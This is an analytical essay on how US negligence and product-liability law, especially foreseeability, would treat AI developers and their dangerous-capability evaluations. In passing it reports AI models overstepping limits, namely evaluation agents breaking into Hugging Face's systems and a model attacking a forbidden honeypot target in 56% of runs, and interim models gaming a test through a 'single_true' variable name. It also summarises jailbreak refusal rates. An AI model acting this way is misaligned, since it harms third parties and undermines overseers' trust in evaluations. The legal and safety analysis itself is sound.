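# Legal duties of care, foreseeability and AI capability evaluations

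## Negligence, product liability and capability evaluations in outline

In the United States, people injured through someone else's fault can sue for compensation under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Judges made most of this law case by case, and each state has its own version. It can apply to a new technology without a statute about that technology, so it already covers companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models. When a model has contributed to an injury, a court will ask whether the developer took reasonable care. The answer depends largely on what the developer knew, or should have known, beforehand.

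Much of that knowledge comes from testing. A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, whether or not it would do so in ordinary use. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The leading developers run many such tests before they release a model and summarise the results in a system card, a report they publish with the model.

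### The four elements of negligence

Negligence means causing injury by failing to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. A plaintiff must establish duty, breach, causation and injury.

An example adapted from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) shows what each of these involves. A company releases a general-purpose model without carefully checking whether criminals could misuse it and without effective safeguards. A criminal uses the model to write a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers. The worm destroys a dairy's control computers, and the dairy sues the company.

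The developer can owe the dairy a duty of care even though the dairy never bought anything from it. Everyone has a general duty to take care not to harm other people's bodies or property, and van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty is much narrower where the loss is only financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan argues that if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, existing doctrine gives the customer no claim in negligence, because the developer owed the customer no duty.

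Breach is conduct that falls short of reasonable care. Here the alleged breach is the decision to release the model without proper misuse testing or safeguards. Courts look to precedent, expert opinion and industry practice, and they generally treat a departure from the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. The case against a developer that skips tests for dangerous capabilities therefore gets stronger as more developers run them.

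Causation has two parts. First, the dairy must show that the worm would not have struck if the company had taken proper care. It cannot show this if the criminal could have written the worm just as easily without the model. Second, the dairy must establish proximate cause, which limits liability to harms closely enough related to the risk that made the conduct careless. Here the harm came through a criminal's misuse of the model, and courts tend not to hold defendants liable for misuse they could not have foreseen.

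The last element, injury, is easy to show in this case because the computers no longer work. Without an injured victim, an alarming test result gives nobody a negligence claim.

### Who must prove what, and to whom

The plaintiff carries the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must persuade the jury that each element is more likely true than not, a far lower standard than in criminal trials. Before the jury can decide the case, the plaintiff must produce enough evidence on each element for a reasonable jury to find in its favour.

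The judge enforces that threshold, decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and rules on which evidence the jury may hear. The jury, made up of twelve or fewer laypeople, settles disputed facts, sets the damages, and decides whether the developer's conduct was reasonable, including whether it tested its model well enough.

Breach is the expensive element for the dairy to prove, because the evidence is in the company's files. Ramakrishnan expects that where a model has behaved egregiously, the plaintiff will usually be able to find enough evidence to reach a jury. The cost of finding it still lowers the claim's settlement value and may keep some people from suing. Ramakrishnan proposes changing the law so that proof of a clear malfunction alone would be enough to send a case to the jury. Most viable tort claims settle, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, so a test record may matter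 mostly because it changes what the two sides think a jury would do with it.

### The three kinds of product defect

Product liability starts from the condition of the product, where negligence starts from the conduct of the company. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack.
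- A design defect is a flaw in the design itself that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.
- A failure to warn is the lack of adequate warnings or instructions about a danger that the maker knew of or could have known of.

US law has not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In 2025, however, a federal trial court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability settles the question for the EU by listing software as a product.

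Even if a court classes a model as a product, product liability leaves gaps. It applies to commercial sale and distribution, so it largely leaves out a model that the developer uses only internally or that somebody steals. Negligence covers both. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model that writes a worm while researchers are assessing it, and the worm escapes from the test environment. Something fairly similar happened in July 2026, when AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not sold Hugging Face a defective product, so any complaint about the break-in itself would more naturally concern how OpenAI ran the test.

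### What developers test, and who does the testing

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the main types of evaluation. Capability tests measure the most that a model can do. To find this, testers use a process called elicitation, in which they try different prompts, supply tools, and sometimes use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound because better elicitation might bring out more.

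Other tests measure how a model tends to behave. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which combine very hard hacking tasks with a tempting target that the model has no permission to attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden target in 56% of runs, and that Astra never did.

Other evaluations test safeguards by having people or other AI models try to get past them. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help) about cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. Those figures are for the model alone, without the filters that OpenAI adds in its products.

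Which results matter depends on the injury. The dairy's lawyers would want the hacking scores and the jailbreak results. A family suing over a suicide would have more use for the results in OpenAI's card on conversations in which signs of self-harm emerge gradually.

Developers continue to test models after release and to learn about them by accident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed in new ways during limited use by the company's staff. The existing pre-release evaluations had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from them.

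Developers run most of these tests themselves, but outsiders run some. For Astra, OpenAI brought in SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, a security company. Anthropic has had researchers at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, test its Claude models. Governments also run tests. The UK AI Security Institute put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network, which the model completed in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

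Internal and external evaluators can reach different findings. OpenAI's own experts saw Astra build a working attack on the official release of a hardened web browser, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings could come before a court.

### One evaluation from threat model to release

OpenAI's virology test for Astra shows how a single evaluation is used in a release decision. The test begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and how the AI would help. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out which test results require which safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only basic technical training, create a known biological or chemical threat. The higher "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

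The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under tort law, one injured person is enough for a lawsuit, so a developer can follow its framework fully and still have tested little that is relevant to a particular plaintiff's case.

OpenAI tests the novice scenario only indirectly in this evaluation. It hypothesizes that novices get stuck in the laboratory because they lack hands-on skill and can't work out why an experiment has failed. So it gives the model 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, written by virologists. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

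OpenAI set its threshold using the scores of 36 human virologists, who averaged 22.1%. It chose the score of the expert at the 78th percentile, which was 30.8%, and rounded it to 31%. Astra scored 55.78%.

Two other figures measure much the same thing. Astra refused some of the questions, and its score is 63.11% if every refusal counts as correct, which is OpenAI's method for getting a cautious upper bound. SecureBio ran its virology test on a pre-release version and got 57.8%, excluding refused questions. All of these figures are well above the threshold, so the choice between them made no difference here. If the result were closer, the choice could matter, and someone would have to explain to a jury why the company made it.

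No single test decides the classification. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level and missed it on the fourth. OpenAI suspects that all the tests Astra passed except the virology test have become too easy to be informative. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests for the Critical level. OpenAI classed it as High in biology as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

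The framework requires a High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, added monitors that block harmful answers, and set up a separate access programme for vetted life-science organisations. SecureBio checked a safeguarded version, which refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones.

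OpenAI's staff then set out the safeguards in an internal Safeguards Report, which went to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders. That group can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protections, but under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees the process. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The leadership found Astra's safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026.

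Approval can be partial. Anthropic released one of its 2026 models in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk work in fields such as biology, while Claude Mythos 5 lifts the relevant blocks for a small number of trusted partners.

All of this leaves records, starting with logs of what the model was asked and what it did. These logs can change how a score should be interpreted. For example, transcripts from a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired showed that some interim versions of the model had inferred how many correct answers to look for from a variable name containing "single_true". The internal memos are the detailed threat scenarios, the Safeguards Report, the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. The outside evaluators have their own reports, which the system card summarises.

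The card is the public document, and OpenAI revised Astra's on 9, 22 and 29 September, once to correct health scores after a configuration error. Its account of the safeguards summarises the internal report and deliberately omits details that might help an attacker, so a plaintiff who has read only the card lacks some of the information the decision-makers had.

### Evidence of care and evidence of knowledge

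The dairy can examine its ruined computers and perhaps the worm, but it cannot learn from them what the developer's tests found or whether anyone argued for a delay. Regulation does not yet fill that gap. Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of these models "anemic" and observes that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. A plaintiff will therefore often have to prove a developer's carelessness from the developer's own test records. The central puzzle is that the same test can show both that a company was careful and that it knew of the danger.

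Astra's cybersecurity results show how this could happen. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. On 1 September, it confirmed that the model was Critical and said it had delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra was on the market two days later, with its most advanced cybersecurity functions restricted.

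Suppose that a criminal had then got past the safeguards and used Astra to write the worm that hit the dairy. OpenAI's lawyers would use these announcements to show the jury that the company looked for the danger, found it, and slowed down to deal with it. The dairy's lawyers would use them to show actual knowledge, since the company knew nearly four weeks before the release that its model might be able to write such a worm. They might add that the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could reply that in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it had stopped the work that did not meet its controls.

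Both sides could properly rely on the documents, because knowledge of a danger makes the harm easier to foresee and raises the amount of care that counts as reasonable, while the precautions are evidence that the company took that care. A developer that never ran the tests would have no such documents to explain, but it would not necessarily be safer from liability. A court can find constructive knowledge, treating the company as if it knew what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The plaintiff would have to prove what the missing tests would have found, however, and Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating their models' risks at all.

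## What must be foreseeable, and to whom

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that courts consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was a proximate cause of the injury. The judge decides whether the harm was foreseeable for the purposes of duty, and the jury usually decides this for breach and proximate cause. Foreseeability is considered at a different level of detail at each stage, so a test score can matter a great deal to the jury even if it hardly matters to the judge.

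### Duty

American judges have argued over this division of labour since at least 1928, when New York's highest court decided *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*. A railway guard accidentally knocked down a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railway owed a duty only to people foreseeably within the zone of danger, which excluded Palsgraf. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that a jury should deal with remote injuries under proximate cause.

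California leaves foreseeability to the judge but frames the question broadly. The California Supreme Court's *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) starts from a statute that makes people liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. A judge may make an exception only where public policy clearly supports it. The judge weighs the foreseeability of harm to the plaintiff, the certainty of the injury, its connection to the defendant's conduct, moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden of imposing a duty, and the availability of insurance.

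The California Supreme Court's *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011) shows how broad the foreseeability question is. A Ralphs driver parked his tractor-trailer on the dirt beside a freeway to eat a snack, in an area signed for emergency parking only. A pickup truck veered off the road at high speed and hit the trailer, killing the pickup's driver, Adelelmo Cabral. An appeal court ruled against his widow because it thought such a collision too remote to foresee. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the judge should ask whether it is generally foreseeable that a vehicle leaving a freeway will hit one stopped beside it, not whether anyone could have predicted an accident at that exact spot. It was the jury's job to weigh details such as the 16 feet between the trailer and the nearest lane, and the jury had put 90% of the fault on Cabral and 10% on the Ralphs driver.

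Two pieces of evidence in that case have close parallels in AI. Highway safety standards advised against any massive obstacle within 30 feet of the traffic lanes, and the court treated guidelines of this kind as support for its view that such collisions are foreseeable. Ralphs's transportation manager had also told drivers not to stop beside freeways because he thought it dangerous. In the dairy's lawsuit, dangerous-capability evaluations and safety frameworks could likewise be evidence of foreseeability. Developers would have little reason to test their models for hacking ability before release if nobody expected criminals to use models for hacking. A California judge may therefore give more weight to the fact that developers run these tests than to any particular model's score.

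The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is closer to Andrews's view. A Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and state courts may choose whether to adopt it. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, and a court can make an exception only for a reason of principle or policy that covers a whole class of cases. The *Restatement* reasons that small changes in the facts can greatly change how much risk is foreseeable, so the question suits a jury better than a general rule. As Steenson (2023) describes it, foreseeability is no longer part of duty and becomes a factor in breach.

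Some states, including Arizona, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Kentucky, no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, according to Abungu, but most still do. Abungu relies heavily on a survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, who found that most courts say they look closely at the individual plaintiff's injury or risk when deciding duty. A handful consistently use general categories. Where the judge looks closely, the evaluation score can matter to duty, because the developer will argue that nothing pointed to this particular attack.

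Removing foreseeability from the duty analysis does not always help the plaintiff, though. Arizona's courts removed it and still held that an employer owed the public no duty over asbestos fibres that workers carried out of the workplace on their clothes, because they found no special relationship or public policy that would create one.

### The people at risk

The duty question also concerns *who* might get hurt. *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) is a landmark for the rule that an injured person can sue a manufacturer without being its customer. In that case, Cardozo held that a carmaker could owe a duty to anyone whose injury was foreseeable. Someone who builds a tool that can break into computer networks can foresee harm to network owners, even if they can't name one.

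Courts limit the group of people to whom a duty is owed. In *Kesner v. Superior Court*, a California court held that employers who used asbestos had to take reasonable care to stop workers from carrying the fibres home. They owed this duty only to members of the workers' households, because it rested on how regular and intense contact in a home is. Courts sometimes widen the group. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts its earlier holding that a taxi company's duty to one man extended to the person who came to his rescue.

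For an AI developer, a threat model can help identify the group at risk. A test of whether a model can attack company networks points to the owners of those networks. A patient whose operation a hospital cancels because the dairy's worm has reached its computers is a more remote victim, although few people who have thought about worms would be surprised by such a case. OpenAI's tests on gradually emerging signs of self-harm point instead to the person using the model.

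### Breach

Once there is a duty, the jury decides whether the developer met it. Jurors consider how likely injury would have seemed to a reasonable person in the developer's position, how severe it might have been, and what precautions the developer could have taken. The law requires more care as the likelihood or severity of injury increases. A test result can be evidence of both. The honeypot results, for example, would give a jury grounds to expect more caution from OpenAI with GPT-5.6 Sol than with Astra.

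The plaintiff does not have to show that the exact injury was foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed others to the same range of dangers, although the second driver will owe far more in damages.

A foreseeable danger does not prove that the defendant was careless. In *Cabral*, the California Supreme Court pointed out that a truck parked beside a freeway in an emergency creates the same foreseeable risk as one parked there for a snack, but the justifications differ. A developer could similarly justify giving a model with a high evaluation score for hacking to vetted security teams, who want to find flaws before criminals do. Releasing a model with the same score to everyone would be much harder to justify.

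Jurors are supposed to judge the developer on what it knew or should have known when it acted, and to avoid hindsight. Suppose a researcher next year uses a new elicitation method to bring out an ability in Astra that nobody had seen. That would not prove that OpenAI knew of the ability when it released the model. At most, it would help show what a better test might have found by the time of release.

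### Actual and constructive knowledge

The phrase "knew or should have known" combines two kinds of knowledge, and *Rowland* helps separate them. Nancy Christian had told her landlord that the handle of her bathroom tap was cracked. A few weeks later it broke in the hand of a guest, James Rowland, and severed tendons and a nerve. Rowland said that she had not warned him. Her complaint to the landlord was evidence of actual knowledge, as an internal memo reporting an alarming test result could be in a case against a developer.

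Christian knew about the crack, and the California Supreme Court said that Rowland could also try to establish that she "realized or should have realized" that it posed an unreasonable risk. A developer could easily end up in the same position, with an evaluation score on file and no agreement about what it means. Even if the company's lawyers say that nobody there saw the result as dangerous, the jury can still ask whether a reasonable developer would have.

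Honestly failing to see a danger does not excuse a defendant. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, describes the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly told him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would take the risk. The stack caught fire, and the court held him to the standard of a reasonable person, no matter how sensible his decision had seemed to him. Rane distinguishes the reasonable person from the average person, who may sometimes text while driving.

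Constructive knowledge covers dangers that the defendant missed but a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The court in *Gulf Refining Co. v. Williams*, a Mississippi case about a fire from a damaged gasoline drum, stated the general rule in terms of harm that a prudent person "would or should have anticipated". Because the rule includes "should", a defendant cannot win just by having no record of the danger.

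However much testing reasonable care requires, some of the relevant knowledge is already public. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. After that announcement, another developer with a comparably capable model would struggle to convince a jury that it had never thought of the danger.

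### How precisely the developer must foresee the harm

Almost any accident becomes unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail. In one California case that *Cabral* discusses, the defendant argued that nobody could have foreseen a stray vehicle hitting a man standing "four feet inside the fog line" on the shoulder of a road. The court rejected this "ultra-specific" way of defining the risk.

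Lawyers in an AI case will have the same dispute over how generally to describe the harm. If a criminal uses a model to break into a dairy's network, the dairy will say it was foreseeable that the model might help someone attack a network. The developer will say that nobody could have predicted that this criminal would combine these particular software flaws, in this order, to attack this dairy on this day. Both statements can be true. But a description can also be too general, because if "AI might hurt someone" is enough, every injury is foreseeable and the requirement no longer limits liability.

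Law students tend to learn the usual answer to what must be foreseeable from a case about a burning rat. Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire* recounts *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, which the Supreme Court of Mississippi decided in 1949. William Daniels, a machinist, was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in an eight-by-ten-foot room where a gas heater had an open flame. Gasoline dripped onto a rat inside the machine. The rat ran towards the heater, and the resulting explosion killed Daniels. His employer argued that it could not have foreseen the rat. The court replied that the negligence lay in having gasoline next to an open flame, and that how the two came together was incidental.

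The type of harm usually has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. The Mississippi Supreme Court (1962) quoted another gasoline case on this point, which held that the defendant should have foreseen "some injury", "not the particular one that did follow".

The rat case may matter even more to AI companies for what the court said about warnings. The employer's witnesses testified that they had repeatedly told workers not to use gasoline for cleaning. The court found no proof that anyone had told Daniels, and it thought the warnings tended instead to show that the employer expected workers to do it. It added that an employer has to make reasonable efforts to enforce its safety rules as well as adopt them. Developers commonly forbid their customers to write malware. By the court's reasoning, a developer that cited such a rule in its defence would also be showing the jury that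 it had foreseen the problem.

Courts examine the match between the risk and the injury most closely when deciding proximate cause. The jury asks whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk that the defendant should have foreseen. *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010) reproduces Section 29 of the Restatement, which expresses the test without the word "foreseeable" by limiting defendants' liability to harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. The test is meant to exclude consequences that are "mere fortuity", in the words of a 2014 US Supreme Court opinion excerpted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*.

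A dangerous-capability evaluation is useful here because the testers have already chosen a level of detail in their threat model. Suppose a developer released a model despite a high score for finding and exploiting software flaws, and a criminal used it to write the worm in the dairy example. That is the risk the test measured, and the particular flaws, like the rat, are details the developer need not have foreseen. If the same model had instead told a user that a poisonous mushroom was safe to eat, the hacking score would not support a claim by the user's family, even if releasing the model with such weak protections against hackers had been careless.

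Abungu warns that a claim can still fail at this stage if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events or reached someone outside the zone of risk. But courts found the injury foreseeable in both accidents he cites on those points, which suggests that they can be generous to claimants. In one, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track and into a second crash, which injured a passenger. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

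AI accidents can also look more bizarre than they are. Nobody could have predicted the exact route that OpenAI's agents took into Hugging Face's systems, but van der Merwe and colleagues had raised the general possibility two years earlier with their example of the escaped worm. A jury could reasonably think that a developer running hacking tests should have considered that possibility.

### When someone else commits the crime

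The criminal's involvement may be the biggest obstacle to the dairy's claim. The developer did not attack anybody, and it will argue that the criminal's decision to attack broke the causal chain between the developer's conduct and the damage. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to accept this defence only when the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse.

In the Colorado rescue case, an appeals court said that even an intentional crime does not break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was within the range of risks to expect from the defendant's conduct, as the Colorado Supreme Court reports. California's highest court applied a similar idea to careless drivers. A highway patrol officer had pulled a car over into the median of a freeway, where a pickup truck hit it. The pickup driver's carelessness did not excuse the officer, because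 oncoming drivers were among the main dangers the officer was supposed to guard against.

A dangerous-capability evaluation can therefore seriously weaken the defence that a crime was unforeseeable. To test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the company has to describe the crime in advance. Once it has also measured how much its model would help, it is awkward for the company to tell a jury that it did not foresee the crime. Tests of safeguards can be just as awkward, because they also record failures. Astra's score on the cyberattack jailbreaks, for example, means that it failed to refuse about one in twelve.

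To show that a crime was foreseeable, an evaluation has to test for the kind of crime that occurred. OpenAI designed its virology test around novices, so the score would be weaker evidence that an attack by an experienced virologist was foreseeable. A thorough test that found no dangerous ability would help the developer, since it would be evidence that a reasonable company had looked and had no reason to expect the crime.

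The developer also has an earlier defence, which is that it owed no duty to protect strangers from criminals. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a woman left her car unlocked with the key in the ignition, and a thief took it and ran into someone. The court held that she had no duty to protect the victim from the thief's driving, because people ordinarily have no duty to control what others do. In later cases it found a duty where the vehicle or equipment was special, such as the bulldozer in a 1955 case, or where there was something special about how or where the owner had left it. The developer will argue that its model is more like the car than the bulldozer, and the dairy's best argument against this is probably test results showing that the model can do things ordinary software cannot.

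In *Kentucky Fried Chicken of Cal., Inc. v. Superior Court*, a case about crime on business premises, the California Supreme Court balanced the foreseeability of a crime against the burden of guarding against it. The more burdensome the precaution, the more foreseeable the crime may have to be before a business has a duty to take it. Such cases involve customers, whom a business has a special duty to protect, but the dairy is a stranger to the developer. If a court applied the same test anyway, modest evidence of hacking ability might justify a duty to train the model to refuse obvious requests for malware. It would take much stronger evidence to justify a duty to keep the model off the market.

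### Whether courts should relax the requirement for AI

Much legal writing on AI starts from the worry that the systems are too opaque and unpredictable for a foreseeability test to work. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot. Accepting this argument at face value would reward developers for building systems they do not understand.

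Abungu replies that the opacity results from the developers' own choices. Engineers always decide what to leave out of a problem, and Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices". For example, someone who designs a coffee machine specifies water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, but leaves out where the beans come from. Developers of AI agents choose complex neural networks over simpler, more transparent methods because the networks perform better, and they choose to give the agent a goal and let it work out the steps. Abungu argues that developers who make these choices for the sake of performance should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

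His proposal covers only personal injuries caused by agents that work with little or no human supervision, and it mainly changes the duty stage. At that stage, judges would treat as foreseeable any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction. Breach and proximate cause would stay as they are.

Abungu imagines a hospital's scheduling agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state where judges look closely at the facts, the developer might win before trial by arguing that nobody could have predicted this particular error. The case would continue under the proposal, and the developer could still show that it had taken reasonable care. The change would not help the dairy, because it lost only computers.

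Abungu anticipates the objection that these systems are unpredictable by nature, and answers that more thoughtful design could reduce the problem considerably. This answer seems inadequate, because a decision tree cannot do the work of a general-purpose agent, and a developer that insisted on transparency would often have no comparable product to sell. Abungu himself accepts that the risks are inseparable from the benefits. His argument does support the view that it is fair for a company that profits from an unpredictable machine to bear more of the cost when it goes wrong, but it does not show that anyone could have foreseen the harm.

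The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a related objection to removing foreseeability from the test for duty. They argue that nobody can take precautions against something unforeseeable, so liability for it is unlikely to make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that the jury would still consider foreseeability later, and that the threat of liability might push developers towards safer designs in general.

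A better practical argument for the proposal is that the plaintiff needs the developer's test records to show what was foreseeable, and a judge who demands specifics at the outset may dismiss the case before the plaintiff has seen them. A broad rule on duty would let the case continue long enough for the plaintiff to get the records. It is hard to say how often this would make a difference. Abungu's main evidence that close scrutiny at the duty stage hurts plaintiffs comes from Kentucky, where judges had ended too many ordinary cases before trial. By his own account, states such as Oregon already presume a duty, so the change would matter most in states such as New York.

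Gabriel Weil, who also favours strict liability for some AI harms, would focus on proximate cause. According to Abungu's summary, Weil wants judges to read foreseeability generously, so that a developer is liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected. Maarten Herbosch similarly thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and he concludes that negligence law needs some refinement but no overhaul.

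*United Novelty* suggests that both are asking for something many courts already do. But neither formula specifies how wide the category should be. "Harm from a misaligned AI" would cover nearly everything that could go wrong with an agent, while "unauthorised intrusion into another company's network during a long task" would be specific enough for a jury to apply. Evaluations can supply categories this specific. They should not alone determine what counts as foreseeable, because a developer could then shrink its liability by testing for fewer harms. This is one reason constructive knowledge matters so much.

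Van der Merwe and colleagues are more doubtful that courts will agree on this. They call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and point out that judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over plainly foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought allowing such claims would harm society or be too hard for courts to manage. A test record wouldn't overcome that reasoning, because the judge has already accepted that the crime was predictable. States have split over gun makers' liability for mass shootings, and they could split over AI in the same way. The dairy might then get to present its evaluation results to a jury in one state but lose on the same evidence in another before its case reaches a jury.

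## What an evaluation result shows about future harm

An evaluation measures what a model did in a test. To connect that result to the harm in the lawsuit, the dairy's lawyers have to argue that the model could write a working worm in the test, that it could do the same for an ordinary criminal, that some criminal would try to use it this way, that the safeguards would fail, and that the worm would then do real damage. The developer will look for the weakest of these claims to dispute.

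The chance of harm is the product of the chances at each step, provided that each is estimated as if the earlier steps have happened. For example, if the chances at five steps were 61%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 50% (invented numbers), the chance of harm would be about 0.3%. In practice, the chances at different steps depend on each other. A criminal skilled enough to get good malware out of a model is also more likely to get past its filters, so anyone who estimates the steps separately will probably understate the risk.

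The plaintiff does not have to prove that harm was probable. The "more likely than not" standard applies to the elements of the claim, so the jury has to find it more likely than not that a reasonable developer would have anticipated this kind of attack. A developer can anticipate an attack that has a 0.3% chance of happening, and if the worm could cripple thousands of businesses, a jury may expect the developer to have taken precautions.

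### The evidence for each step

Capability evaluations supply the evidence for the first step, but even there a high score can mislead. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) points out that many models have trained on nearly the entire searchable internet, including most published tests. A model may do well because it has already seen the answers. Companies also give the same test different weight. OpenAI uses SecureBio's virology test to help classify its models, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's score of 48.3% only to show a trend, because all the models already beat the human experts.

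The second step concerns how much the model helps a person. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. In Anthropic's trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group 25% and the Claude group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. All the participants still ran into critical failures.

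Someone with a good written plan for a weapon is still some way from having one. Anthropic finds it hard to tell from tests of such planning how much Claude would help somebody through months of real work. It does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and Anthropic has to test the model on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Hacking tests have less of this problem, because testers can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in.

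Evidence that somebody would misuse a model comes from crime reports, intelligence and the developer's own monitoring, because no test of the model can show it. Anthropic (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted misuse of Claude in seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse. According to the radio station WDBO, unnamed actors had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Having published the report, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected another attempt. The report is weaker evidence about misuse of Anthropic's most powerful models, which were involved in only one case.

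Most of the evidence about safeguards comes from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get past them. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across many questions. On average, more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025.

A jailbreak test measures only the filters that are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's August 2026 disclosure that roughly 50,000 contractors had access to Claude without bioweapon filters between May 2025 and April 2026. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even attackers with only basic technical training. A plaintiff arguing that safeguards would fail could learn more from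 a record like this than from a jailbreak score.

The last step depends largely on the victim. A dairy running old software on its control computers has much weaker defences than the fully hardened target that withstood Astra in Irregular's tests. For biological weapons, there is fortunately little evidence to go on. Anthropic notes that terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties, and it justifies its precautions by the possible scale of a future attack.

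### Positive and negative results

A test can give the wrong answer even at the first step, which is finding out whether a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have the ability. A test detects it in 70% of those models and gives a false alarm for 5% of the other 900. It therefore flags 70 models that have the ability and 45 that don't, so the chance that a flagged model has it is 70 out of 115, or about 61%.

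The test clears 855 safe models and misses 30 dangerous ones, so a model that tests negative still has a 3.4% chance of having the ability. If weak elicitation cuts the detection rate to 40%, the test misses 60 dangerous models, and that chance rises to about 6.6%.

| Result | Models with the ability | Models without it | Chance of having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 70% detection | 70 | 45 | 61% |
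| Negative, 70% detection | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| Positive, 40% detection | 40 | 45 | 47% |
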